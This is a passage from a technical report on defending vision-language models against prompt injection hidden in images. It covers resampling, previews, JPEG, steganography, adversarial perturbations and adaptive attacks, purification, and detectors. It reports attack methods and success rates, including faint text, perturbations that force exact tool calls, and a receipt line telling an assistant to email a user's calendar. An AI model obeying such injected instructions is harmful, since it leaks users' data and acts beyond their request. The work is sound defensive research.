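The tests also defined "hidden" differently. Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked whether people could find the second picture in the large image, while Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked only whether a model could read the text in the large image. Letters that a person can read but a model can't would not count as hidden in the 2020 test but could in the 2026 one.

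A service should therefore use area averaging, or a kernel that widens with the ratio, because it blocks the attack that is easiest to hide from people and adds little overhead. But Trail of Bits is right that this can't be the whole defence. These methods don't stop coarse letters, and a provider may resize the image again with a method unknown outside the company.

### Showing the user the model's copy

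Whatever method a service uses, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the input that the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs. Resizing hides an instruction only if the person sees one version of the image and the model reads another. If both get the same pixels, the person can usually read any text that the model can, and can then cancel the request.

Unlike area averaging, a preview works whether the hidden letters emerge through aliasing or averaging, because it shows the image after they have emerged. It requires no knowledge of the attack and produces no false positives. But the service has to control the final size, because if the provider later shrinks the image, the model receives different pixels from those in the preview.

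Screens also rescale pictures, so a preview may not show the same pixels the model receives. A chat window may shrink the 1,269-pixel copy of a receipt to 300 pixels wide, and the browser's resampling then creates another version. The preview should open at full size, with one image pixel for each screen pixel, or at a whole-number enlargement. A thumbnail can link to that view, but users shouldn't approve the image based on the thumbnail alone.

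The more serious objection is that people won't look at the previews. Someone who uploads ten receipts already knows what they show. Asking for approval every time would probably teach people to click without reading. A better design would ask only about images that changed, for instance when software finds words in the small copy that it couldn't find in the original. The service could then show the two versions side by side with the new words marked. With a comparison like ScaleGuard's, the user would then judge the result, so a false alarm would mean a quick look instead of a rejected file.

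A preview can't prevent harm from the many images that nobody looks at. For example, a program may process receipts from an inbox overnight, and a web agent may open hundreds of pictures that its user never sees. For these images, the service has to rely on refusal, safe resampling and limits on what the model can do. It can also store the exact copy that the model received, so that an investigator can later find out why the model sent a strange email.

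Previews seem worth having in any product where a person chooses the image, because they add little work once the service makes a single final copy. How often they would stop an attack is unknown.

### What lower resolution costs

A small size limit keeps token costs down and makes the image easier to preview in full, but it reduces accuracy on anything with small print. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* gives the example of a handwritten insurance form and notes that details like its small email and phone fields tend to become unreadable first.

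*InSight-doc* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on four sets of questions about documents. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged about 50% with pages at 50 DPI (roughly 425 by 550 pixels) and about 68% at 100 DPI. Most of the text is still readable at 50 DPI, so a person glancing at the page might not expect so large a drop.

The benefit of extra pixels levels off. In *FinDocMRE* (2026), a test on financial documents, GPT-5 and another advanced model improved as the resolution rose from 60 to 110 DPI and gained little beyond that. An A4 page at 110 DPI measures about 910 by 1,286 pixels, almost the same as the 924 by 1,307 that Claude's standard tier allows. A service may therefore lose little by shrinking ordinary printed pages to that size itself. Google similarly says that quality for PDFs usually stops improving at its "medium" setting.

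Pages full of small figures need more care. *VisualDeltas* (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on dense tables and found that accuracy doubled as images went from 10% to 100% of their original width and height. Accuracy on questions about ordinary photos depended less on size. *VisualOverload* (2025) found that, in crowded scenes, text reading improved strongly with resolution, but performance on most other tasks levelled off above 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, where the tested models begin to shrink images themselves.

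Extracted text can make up for some of what is lost in resizing. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) compared low and high resolution on questions about tables. Higher resolution added 17.1 percentage points when the model received only images, but nothing when it also received text extracted from the page by other software. Higher resolution still helped with questions about figures. Extracted text can also carry hidden content to the model, so a sanitising service should extract text from the final copy, not the original upload.

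Enlarging an image can lower a model's score, as shrinking it can. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models about the fonts, sizes and colours of printed text. Shrinking the images to a quarter of their width and height lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash by more than 12 points each, while doubling the size lowered GPT-5.2's score by 4.4 points.

Lower resolution doesn't always save money. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, an article from the model reseller OpenRouter, Pola reports that GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% on a set of picture-based exam questions at "low" detail and 79.0% at the default. The low setting cost more per question (5.1 cents versus 4.5) because the model produced more reasoning to compensate for the poorer images.

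A model can also start with a small image and zoom in where necessary. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to request enlarged crops from a high-resolution version of the page, which raised its average at 50 DPI by 16.4 points. But each crop contains detail missing from the small copy, so a footnote that was illegible in the preview may become a readable instruction. A service that offers such a tool should cut the crops from the cleaned image, check each one as it would a new upload, and show the user which parts the model enlarged.

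## Lossy re-encoding and other changes to the pixels

An image at its final size can still contain hidden data or an adversarial perturbation in its fine detail. Saving it as a JPEG discards some of that detail. Many services use JPEG anyway, because a photo saved as a PNG is often too large to send to a model, so any protection from JPEG takes them little extra work. The amount of protection depends on what someone has hidden and whether they planned for compression.

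### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG software processes an image in five steps:

1. It converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Many programs then keep only one pair of colour values for every square of four pixels, since people notice detail in brightness more than in colour.
2. It divides the brightness and colour layers into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
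3. It rewrites the 64 values in each block as 64 frequency coefficients. One depends only on the block's average. Each of the others measures how much of a particular striped or checked pattern the block contains, from broad patterns to very fine ones.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss.

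To display the picture, a program multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the earlier steps. Apart from the reduction in colour detail, nearly all the loss comes from the rounding:

decoded coefficient = step × round(coefficient / step)

With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 7 becomes 0.44, which rounds to 0, so its pattern disappears. A coefficient of 40 becomes 2.5, which rounds to 3 and decodes as 48, so its pattern survives and is slightly stronger.

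Step sizes depend on the pattern and the quality setting. In the tables that most software uses, the steps for brightness range from 10 to 121 at quality 50 and from 5 to 61 at quality 75. Finer patterns generally have larger steps, so faint, fine patterns are the most likely to vanish.

### Data in the lowest bits

Steganography that uses the last binary digit of each colour value turns the white paper of a receipt into a random-looking mixture of 254s and 255s. The JPEG coefficients of such a block, apart from the average, are typically about 0.5. At quality 75 the smallest quantisation step is 5, so a coefficient has to reach 2.5 to avoid rounding to zero, and almost none do. The block therefore comes out in a single shade, which erases the message. *Odysseus* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes lowest-bit data as irretrievable after JPEG compression.

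A model probably could not read such hidden data. Reading the message requires the exact value of every pixel in the right order, and a change of one level in 255 is like faint noise to the vision encoder. If the provider resizes the image, those values are lost before the model receives it.

There is some evidence that models can read messages hidden in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually acted on such messages when the accompanying prompt asked them to decode the image. But another model scored the final answers, which doesn't directly measure how many bits the models recovered. The prompt also had to request the decoding, and an employee forwarding a supplier's receipt would have no reason to ask for it.

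A model that can call tools could use one to extract a hidden message. In *Odysseus*, the attacker gives the model a tool for this. An agent that can run its own code could also extract a message if it has access to a file with the original pixel values. Re-encoding prevents this for ordinary lowest-bit data, provided the tools receive only the re-encoded copy.

### Faint letters survive

By contrast, models can read text drawn on an image without an extraction tool, even when it is too faint for people to notice. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, placed a line of text over a phone's screen at various opacities and asked six models to read the screenshots. At 2% opacity, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials. Qwen3-VL-Plus read it in 19, and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model for operating phones, in 18.

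Black text at 2% opacity makes white paper about five levels darker, from 255 to 250. That is only a few times larger than a lowest-bit change, but all the pixels in a stroke change in the same direction. In a block entirely inside a large letter, the coefficient for average brightness falls by 8 × 5 = 40. With a quantisation step of 16, the letter still decodes as 250 and the paper as 255, so JPEG doesn't fade the hidden text there. Small letters with thin strokes lose more contrast.

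Zhang, Xie and colleagues also hid an app's icon in the two colour layers of an image that appeared plain white, and the models identified it. They used PNG screenshots, so they didn't test whether the icon would survive JPEG compression. JPEG stores colour in less detail than brightness, which would damage fine lettering hidden this way, but a large coloured shape has little fine detail to lose and could survive.

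### Steganography built for compression

Someone who expects JPEG compression can hide data in the coefficients instead of the pixels. With a quantisation step of 16, a coefficient of 32 could stand for 0 and 48 for 1. Compressing the image again with the same step and blocks leaves both values unchanged. Even a step of 10 only changes them to 30 and 50, which are still closest to 32 and 48. This method holds less data than the lowest bits of every pixel, but it can still hold a short instruction to a program.

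Newer methods train one neural network to hide a message and another to recover it, with simulated compression in between. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors and twelve ways of hiding pictures or text. The compression applied by social media platforms destroyed many of the hidden messages, but methods whose training simulated that compression could adapt to it. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) presents a method that generates a new picture around the secret, and it also treats JPEG compression as a normal hazard to withstand.

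Detection is a weak alternative because an attacker can choose a hiding method that the defender has never seen. The detectors that Sun and colleagues tested ran in milliseconds and were nearly perfect on the kinds of images and hiding methods in their training data, but they were much less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Hidden data of this kind is a minor risk for most AI services, because it needs a program to decode it. Sun and colleagues, for example, describe malware that itself decodes commands hidden in social media images. A service can reduce the risk further by not giving its model a general tool for extracting hidden data.

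### The old defence against adversarial perturbations

JPEG has a longer history as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which researchers first studied in image classifiers. In *A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images* (2016), Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found that JPEG often restored the correct label when the perturbation was small, but was not enough against larger ones.

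Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, a form of smoothing, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had access to the classifier but didn't know about the defence, and 90% when the attacker had no access to either. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image to a random size and added random padding. Their entry came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition for defences.

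Most of the attackers in these tests had not prepared for the defence. To make a perturbation, an attacker normally computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. Changing a JPEG coefficient from 7 to 7.1 has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. With random resizing, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next.

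Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found ways around both problems. For JPEG and similar steps, they ran the real transformation on the image but calculated the gradient as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. Because compression alters most pixels only slightly, this approximation usually points in a useful direction. For random transformations, they averaged over many possible outcomes:

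maximise the average over t of log P(target | t(x + δ))

Here x is the image, δ is the perturbation, t is one random transformation, and P is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The resulting perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions instead of one.

These adaptive attacks reduced classifiers protected by Guo's and Xie's defences to 0% accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on making gradients hard to compute. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

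### Why fragility proves little

The simple argument for these defences is that perturbations depend on precise pixel values, so compression removes the perturbations by changing those values.

The evidence shows only that many perturbations made without compression in mind stop working after compression. Others may still work, and an attacker needs only one. Adding JPEG in effect creates a new system, JPEG followed by the model. The attacker can then search for a perturbation that fools this system, and tests of the old perturbations are little help in predicting whether that search will succeed.

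Suppose the attacker can change each pixel's brightness by up to 16 levels, a common limit in research. If the changes go up and down at random, the coefficients typically change by about 16. At quality 75, JPEG would remove most of the changes to the finest patterns, where the rounding steps are around 50, but keep most of the changes to the broad ones, where the steps are between 5 and 10. The attacker can also choose changes that will survive. For example, darkening a whole block by 16 levels changes one coefficient by 128. JPEG can't remove all such changes without also removing the shading and shapes of an ordinary photo.

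A fragile perturbation is still worth destroying, because some attackers won't know about the defence or will lack the means to adapt. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's result means that a service shouldn't take success against these attackers as evidence that it is secure against attackers who can adapt.

### The May 2026 tests

Yang, Yang and colleagues tested several of the same treatments on vision-language models in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026). Their attack changes which question the model answers. In one set of tests, the user asked whether a photo contained any cutlery, and the perturbation was meant to make the model respond as if the user had asked which animal was in the picture, and to answer that it was a sheep.

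Yang and colleagues trained each perturbation to raise the probability of that answer. They also trained it to push the model's internal values, in the middle layers where it combines text and image, towards those produced by the attacker's question and a picture of a sheep. A penalty on fine-grained noise made the perturbation smoother. They changed colour values by at most 16 levels, and trained the perturbation to withstand scaling, rotation, blur, noise and changes in brightness, but not JPEG compression.

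The defence tests used perturbations made on one open model, MiniGPT4-llama2, to attack that model and four others: MiniGPT4-vicuna, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 90 to 100% of cases on everyday photos from the MSCOCO collection and in 70 to 100% on ImageNet photos. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the five models for each defence. The last column covers TextVQA, a set of photos that contain writing.

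| Defence | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 5–25% | 17–39% | 13–35% |
| Random rotation, up to 15 degrees | 10–23% | 22–35% | 15–32% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 6–13% | 17–19% | 7–25% |
| Random masking | 0–1% | 1–4% | 2–10% |
| Partial views | 0–53% | 7–72% | 0–55% |

JPEG compression greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but about one in six still worked on ImageNet. Random resizing, with the same range of sizes as Xie's 2018 defence, was generally less effective. Resizing and rotation both still stopped many attacks even though the perturbations were trained on similar transformations, so training against a defence doesn't guarantee that the attack will work.

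Random masking worked best. The software made five copies of the image, turned a random 20% of the pixels in each copy black, ran the model on each, and took a majority vote among the five answers. Losing a fifth of the pixels matters little for recognising a sheep, but it could easily make the digits on a receipt ambiguous. Voting is also hard to use with an assistant that writes long answers or makes tool calls, because five acceptable responses may all differ.

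The partial-view defence showed the model three crops of the image, then supplied the model's answers as hints alongside the full image. The full image still contained the perturbation, which may explain why the attack succeeded in more than half of cases on some models.

These numbers probably make the defences look better than they are. Yang and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to JPEG, masking or partial views, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would have done. The five models are also old. Small differences between the rates mean little. Yang and colleagues mention 500 images per collection, but the percentages fit a test of roughly 100, in which 6% and 13% are six and thirteen images.

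### Attacks from one model to another

An attacker can compute gradients only for a model whose weights, the numbers inside it, are available. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so someone attacking those models with a perturbation usually has to make it on an open model and hope it also works on the target.

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues found that this almost never worked when the attacker needed an exact output. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models. In 100 tasks, the image had to make the model reveal a particular piece of private information, and in another 100 it had to make the model produce a particular tool call with the correct arguments.

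Two methods failed every time on all six models. One of them optimised the image jointly on three small open models, with no limit on how much it could change the pixels. A third method had a success rate of at most 1% on private information and 10% on tool calls. Its best result, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be partly due to the model reading the instruction as ordinary text, because the method steers the image towards a picture of the written instruction.

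The contrast with the May study has two likely causes. First, Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model said "sheep" in any sentence, whereas a tool call fails if one character is wrong. A classifier chooses among K labels, but a language model with a vocabulary of N tokens can produce N^L outputs of length L, which leaves far more ways to miss the target. Second, the models in the May study were close relatives, most of them built around the same vision encoder. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded in only 13 to 29% of cases with no defence in place, even when Yang and colleagues made the perturbations on its predecessor.

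The risk depends on whether the attacker has the exact weights that the service runs, not on whether the model is open or closed. The perturbations in Chen and colleagues' tests also failed on the open-weight targets, including larger models from the same families as the ones used to make them. But a company that uses a popular open-weight model unchanged lets attackers work directly on the model it runs, because anyone can download the same file. Direct attacks of this kind succeed on nearly every image in published tests.

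Such a company has the most reason to use pixel treatments and to test them against an attacker who knows about them. Further training on the company's own data changes the model's weights, but attacks transferred between related models in the May study, which suggests that the company shouldn't rely on a modest change for protection. For a service that uses a closed model, a perturbation that produces an exact tool call is currently a much smaller worry than plain writing in the picture, which JPEG compression only partly weakens.

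### Purification by a generative model

A stronger treatment redraws the image. DiffPure, a method from 2022, adds random noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to remove it. In simplified form, the first stage computes

noisy = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The noise drowns out the perturbation. The diffusion model then produces a clean picture that is plausible given what remains, and it has no reason to put the perturbation back.

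Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tested DiffPure on three open models: Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-v1.5. The attacks had five goals, such as leaking private information or making the model refuse to answer. Before purification, they had average success rates of 91% to nearly 100%. After purification, none succeeded. Again, the attackers hadn't adapted to the defence.

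However, purification damages text in images. On a general test of vision-language models, scores dropped most on questions that required reading. When asked for the combined price of two bottles of wine, at $139.99 and $109.99, the model correctly answered $249.98 from the unpurified picture but $233.98 from the purified one. An expense assistant that made this kind of error would file a believable but wrong claim, which is worse than reporting that it couldn't read the receipt. Purification also raised the average response time from 3.28 to 7.22 seconds and used about 2.7 GiB more graphics memory.

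Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a lighter alternative that doesn't change the pixels. They noticed that the attacks depended on a few of the visual tokens the model makes from an image. Blanking certain small groups of tokens stopped the attack, while blanking most groups had no effect. Their software measures how strongly each token affects the model's internal state before the model produces its first word, then blanks the most influential 5%. This cut the average success rate of the same attacks to below 2% and added only 0.22 seconds.

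The defence was no longer near-perfect against attackers who knew how it worked, but it still reduced the success of attacks meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. With changes of up to 32 levels, the best adaptive attack succeeded in 19% of cases, compared with 83% without the defence. With changes of up to 64 levels, the figures were 32% and 68%.

The method also lowers Qwen2-VL's performance on harmless images. The model's score on the general test fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on tiny objects in very large photos fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. The method needs access to the model's internals, so only companies that run the model themselves can use it, and these are often the companies most exposed to perturbations.

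### What compression and blur cost

JPEG's effect on legitimate content depends heavily on the quality setting. Black print on white paper has such strong contrast that most of its coefficients survive at quality 75. Pencil is more vulnerable. For example, a vertical pencil line one pixel wide might run down the fourth column of a block, with a brightness of 245 on paper of 255. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the line decodes at about 246, almost as dark as before. At quality 50, it decodes at about 252 and loses most of its contrast.

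Also at quality 50, the large hidden letters in the earlier example kept all their contrast, although they were only half as dark as the pencil line. JPEG compression preserves broad shapes better than thin ones, so a service that lowers the quality to remove faint hidden text may erase a customer's handwriting first.

The reduction in colour detail is more likely to affect charts. When the software keeps one pair of colour values for every four pixels, a red line one pixel wide shares its colour values with the white background next to it and turns paler. If two thin lines differ mainly in colour, the model may match them to the wrong labels. Most JPEG software has a setting, usually called 4:4:4, that keeps all the colour values. It makes the file somewhat larger but is a sensible choice for charts and screenshots.

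Blur does more damage to small print. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours on either side spreads a one-pixel-wide line over three pixels and cuts its contrast to a third. The narrow gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 can fill in. Shrinking an image removes similar detail, so a blur of comparable strength would probably reduce accuracy about as much as the low page resolution did in the *InSight-doc* tests. Blur would also be a poor defence against Yang and colleagues' perturbations, which they trained to withstand it. Generic blurring did nothing against the coarse letters that appear when an image shrinks.

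The evidence on benefits is better than that on drawbacks. Yang and colleagues measured how much JPEG compression reduced attacks, but not how many ordinary questions the models still answered correctly afterwards. A service that handles small print or handwriting has to measure any loss of accuracy on its own images by comparing the model's answers before and after compression.

Quality 90 is a reasonable starting point for documents. Its brightness steps range from 2 to 24, which still ruins ordinary lowest-bit data but does little harm to pencil marks. It removes less of an adversarial perturbation than quality 75. For a service that uses a closed model, that compromise seems worthwhile, because misread receipts are a daily problem and perturbations that transfer are rare. A company running an unmodified open-weight model might use a lower quality and accept more damage to its images,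 or keep the higher quality and work harder to limit what the model can do.

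## Instructions the model can simply read

An attacker can put an instruction in an image as ordinary text, without relying on transparency, resizing or fine detail. Suppose a supplier's receipt has a printed line below the total telling an AI assistant to email the employee's calendar to a stranger. JPEG compression, area averaging and rebuilding the file would all leave that line as readable as the total.

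### Why pixel changes can't separate the two

The argument has three premises:

1. The service has to read text in images. The expense assistant can't file a claim without the total.
2. An injected instruction is also text in an image, and an attacker can write it in the same font, size and colour as the total.
3. A pixel treatment depends on properties such as contrast and size. It affects two equally clear lines of print in the same way, whatever they say.

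Any image treatment harsh enough to make the instruction unreadable will also make the total unreadable.

The first premise doesn't hold for every service. An app that identifies plants doesn't need to read text, so it could find any lettering in a photo and paint over it. The second premise holds only for instructions at least as clear as the faintest text the service needs. A company whose receipts were all in crisp black print could erase everything paler than mid-grey, which would force attackers to use text that people can see. But real receipts fade, and people write on them in pencil, so the company has to keep faint text.

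Software could recognise instructions by their meaning and remove them. For example, a program could read "Total 48.20" as information and "email the calendar to this address" as a command, and blank out only the command. This may well work, but the program has to understand the text as well as process the pixels, and it will sometimes get it wrong.

A detector often can't tell from meaning alone whether text is malicious, because harmless text can contain instructions too. Nearly every invoice has one, such as "please pay within 30 days". *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts in documents, uses itself as an example. The paper quotes many prompts without hiding any, so a detector that looked only for prompts would wrongly flag it.

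*MPIDetector* (2026) tested how well models judge the intent of a text, using 210 injected texts and 120 harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected every injection, but its overall accuracy was 90.91%, so it must also have flagged 30 harmless texts, a quarter of them. Doubao-seed-1.6-flash flagged no harmless texts but missed 60 injections. Newer models would probably do better on both counts, but a model that reads a text to judge it can also follow an instruction in that text.

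### How often a readable instruction works

A model may read an instruction without following it. In *Repeat-After-Me*, published in September 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how often an attacker could get a model to act. They used the same 100 tool-call tasks on which pixel perturbations had almost always failed. In each task, the user asks an ordinary question about a document image, and the attacker needs the model to make an exact, unrelated tool call, such as one to pay a bill. The model's instructions allowed it to use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it.

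The attack adds one line of text at the top of the document. Another model proposes different wordings, tries them on the target and refines the most promising ones, for up to 1,600 attempts per document. The attack succeeded on 47% of the documents with GPT-5.5, 47% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier method, which describes the attacker's request in plain language without refining it, succeeded on 9%, 0% and 18%, respectively.

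Most attackers would do worse, because they don't know the user's question and can't practise on the user's assistant. When Chen and colleagues moved finished lines to other documents with other questions, the lines worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines refined on Claude worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A supplier who doctors a receipt without knowing which assistant will read it should expect results closer to these rates.

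Newer models seem harder to attack. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Some tasks required the model to use a browser through screenshots. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with an automated safety check switched on. Without the check, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% of the attacks with full access to its tools and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. But Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measures how well old attacks carry over to new models. The 2026 results from Chen and colleagues show how much an attacker can gain by refining a line of text against the target model itself.

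### Faint text, and text that models read but ignore

Chen and colleagues also lowered the contrast of the injected line in steps, until its background nearly matched the page. On Claude Opus 4.7, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 26% at about half contrast and to zero at the next step. On GPT-5.5 it fell more slowly and reached zero at the faintest setting. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the faintest text still worked in 77% of cases. Gemini was also the most vulnerable to small print. With letters set at 8 pixels, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases on Gemini, 7% on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5.

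An attacker who targets the first two models therefore has to use clearly visible text, which an employee who looks at the image has a fair chance of noticing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the employee might see nothing unusual. Nagaraja and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the older GPT-4-turbo. Their best faint text worked in 64% of attempts when it was slightly brighter than the background, but in only 18% when it matched the background's average colour. Those attacks were also easier because the model received the image without a user request.

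A model that doesn't follow a command in faint text may still be able to read it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, put commands into images of document pages and tested separately whether models could copy the commands out and whether they obeyed them. Some commands told the model to add a marker after its answer, and others told it to put the answer in a particular format. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out more than 90% of each kind correctly but obeyed 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano copied out more than half of the commands and obeyed none.

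The user's request can change this. On the same images, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out the operation described on the page every time the user's typed request permitted it. An employee who types "do whatever this letter asks" may therefore remove a protection that worked before.

### What simple defences left

Chen and colleagues tried seven defences on the images they had already made. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still produced the attacker's tool call.

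| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: call only tools the user asked for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
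| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The effect of warnings in the prompt depended heavily on the model. Telling the model to call only the tools that the user asked for cut the attack success rate on Claude from 47% to 8% but made almost no difference on GPT-5.5. Halving the resolution was the best defence for GPT-5.5, which fits its poor response to small print, but more than half of the attacks on Gemini still worked. The table covers attacks only, so it doesn't show how many of the users' questions the models could still answer from a blurred document.

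In the OCR rows, the model received the image as well as the extracted text, so removing the injection from the transcript still left it in the picture. This may be why the filtered transcript worked less well than the full one, which included the attacker's line but had a notice before and after it saying not to follow instructions inside.

Chen and colleagues made all the images against undefended models and didn't adapt them to any of the defences. An attacker who refined the wording against a defended system would probably do better than these figures, especially against a warning in plain language.

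### Classifying the extracted text

A service can also screen the image before the main model receives it, but the checker needs OCR to read text in the picture. Breitinger and colleagues point out that tools which extract only a file's text and metadata can't read faint writing in an image, though a model can read it.

The simplest design extracts the words with OCR and passes them to a text classifier. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing text detectors this way on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly from attacks on web agents. The best detector caught 29% of the attacks, and the other four caught 7% or less. False alarm rates were 2% or below. Many of the attacks used a fake button or pop-up whose words seem innocent on their own, such as an invitation to click a link, and extracting the words discards the appearance that made them deceptive.

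*WAInjectBench* (2025), the benchmark that Du and colleagues built on, found that text detectors and image detectors catch different attacks. Text detectors missed nearly all the pop-ups, but GPT-4o caught 75% of them when given the screenshot. The best text detectors did better on explicit instructions that an attacker had styled to match the page. A service that screens images therefore has a reason to use both.

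SnapGuard combines OCR with a list of suspicious phrases, such as requests for passwords, and a measure of how much fine structure varies across the image. It caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images (14% of harmless screenshots), taking 1.8 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. GPT-4o, asked directly whether an image was malicious, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard makes too many errors to be used for refusing images automatically, but it could still be useful for deciding which images deserve a closer look.

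### Looking for text that people would miss

A checker can instead look for text that is present but hard to notice. *PhantomLint* does this for structured documents such as PDFs by comparing the text stored in the file with the text that OCR finds on the displayed page. Any stored text that OCR doesn't find is suspicious, regardless of its content.

A photo has no stored text to compare, but a service can read it twice, once as it is and once with faint contrasts exaggerated. A person may have missed any words that appear only in the second reading. Du and colleagues describe a government form that looked normal until the second reading revealed instructions to override the user's task. Without this step, SnapGuard's detection rate fell from 66% to 57%.

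SnapGuard exaggerates contrast by inverting only pixels brighter than 240 on a scale of 255, which exposes some faint text but not all. If the letters have a value of 235 on paper of 250, the paper becomes 5 and the letters stay at 235, so they stand out. But the black text at 2% opacity that several models could read has a value of about 250 on paper of 255. Both values are above the threshold, so they become 5 and 0, and the text is as faint as before. A better checker would stretch the contrast separately within each small area of the image.

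This method can also flag faint but legitimate marks, such as the print on old thermal receipts, pencil notes and a pale "COPY" across a page. As with text that appears after resizing, the service can show the user the extra words instead of rejecting the file. The method doesn't catch clear print that nobody reads, which is how an attacker would write instructions for GPT-5.5.

### Replacing the image with text

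The most drastic form of screening withholds the image from the main model. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest replacing it with a sanitised description tailored to the user's question. Replacing an image with a transcript can make an injection more effective, even though transcripts seem safer because software can inspect them. Liu and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B the same documents in three forms. It carried out the injected command in 71% of cases when given the original text, 42% when given an OCR transcript of the page image, where OCR errors weakened the commands, and 1% when given the image itself.

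Extracting fixed fields avoids this problem, as it does for metadata. For the receipt, an isolated reader fills in the date, currency, total and merchant, and software rejects any value in the wrong format. The main model never receives the picture or the sentence about the calendar. Merchant names are free text, so the service should match them to a list of known suppliers or show them only to a person.

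Extraction can lose or distort information the main model needs. If the reader mistakes 48.20 for 43.20, the main model cannot catch the error because it never sees the image. A field for the total may not show that a diner crossed out the printed amount and wrote in a tip. A number from a table means little without its column heading, and the meaning of a form may depend on which box someone ticked. Colour, stamps, signatures and damage to a photographed parcel are lost unless the designer made a field for them. The main model also cannot answer a simple follow-up question, such as whether the bill included alcohol, if nobody anticipated it. Extraction therefore suits a narrow task such as expense claims better than a general assistant.

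### Turning text into images

In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues take the opposite approach. They propose converting all untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, into pictures of black print on white before the model receives it. They reason that companies mainly use text to train models to follow instructions, and mainly use images as things to describe. When they gave six models conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one.

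Rendering text as an image never increased the success rate of fixed attacks on the ten models tested. On one set of tasks, the success rate fell from 75% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 55% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a harder test, the researchers combined two automated attack methods with 144 hours of work by seven human experts, who could adapt to the defence. They counted a case as a success for the attackers if any attack worked. In this test, the defence reduced the success rate from 98% to 10% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83% to 31% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 98% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

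Models are somewhat less accurate when they read text from pictures and exact characters matter. On a software repair test, two of three models solved 9 or 10 percentage points fewer problems. Liu and colleagues found that most models answered ordinary questions about as well from page images as from text. But on questions that required combining two passages, Qwen3-VL-8B's score from images was only 62% of its score from text.

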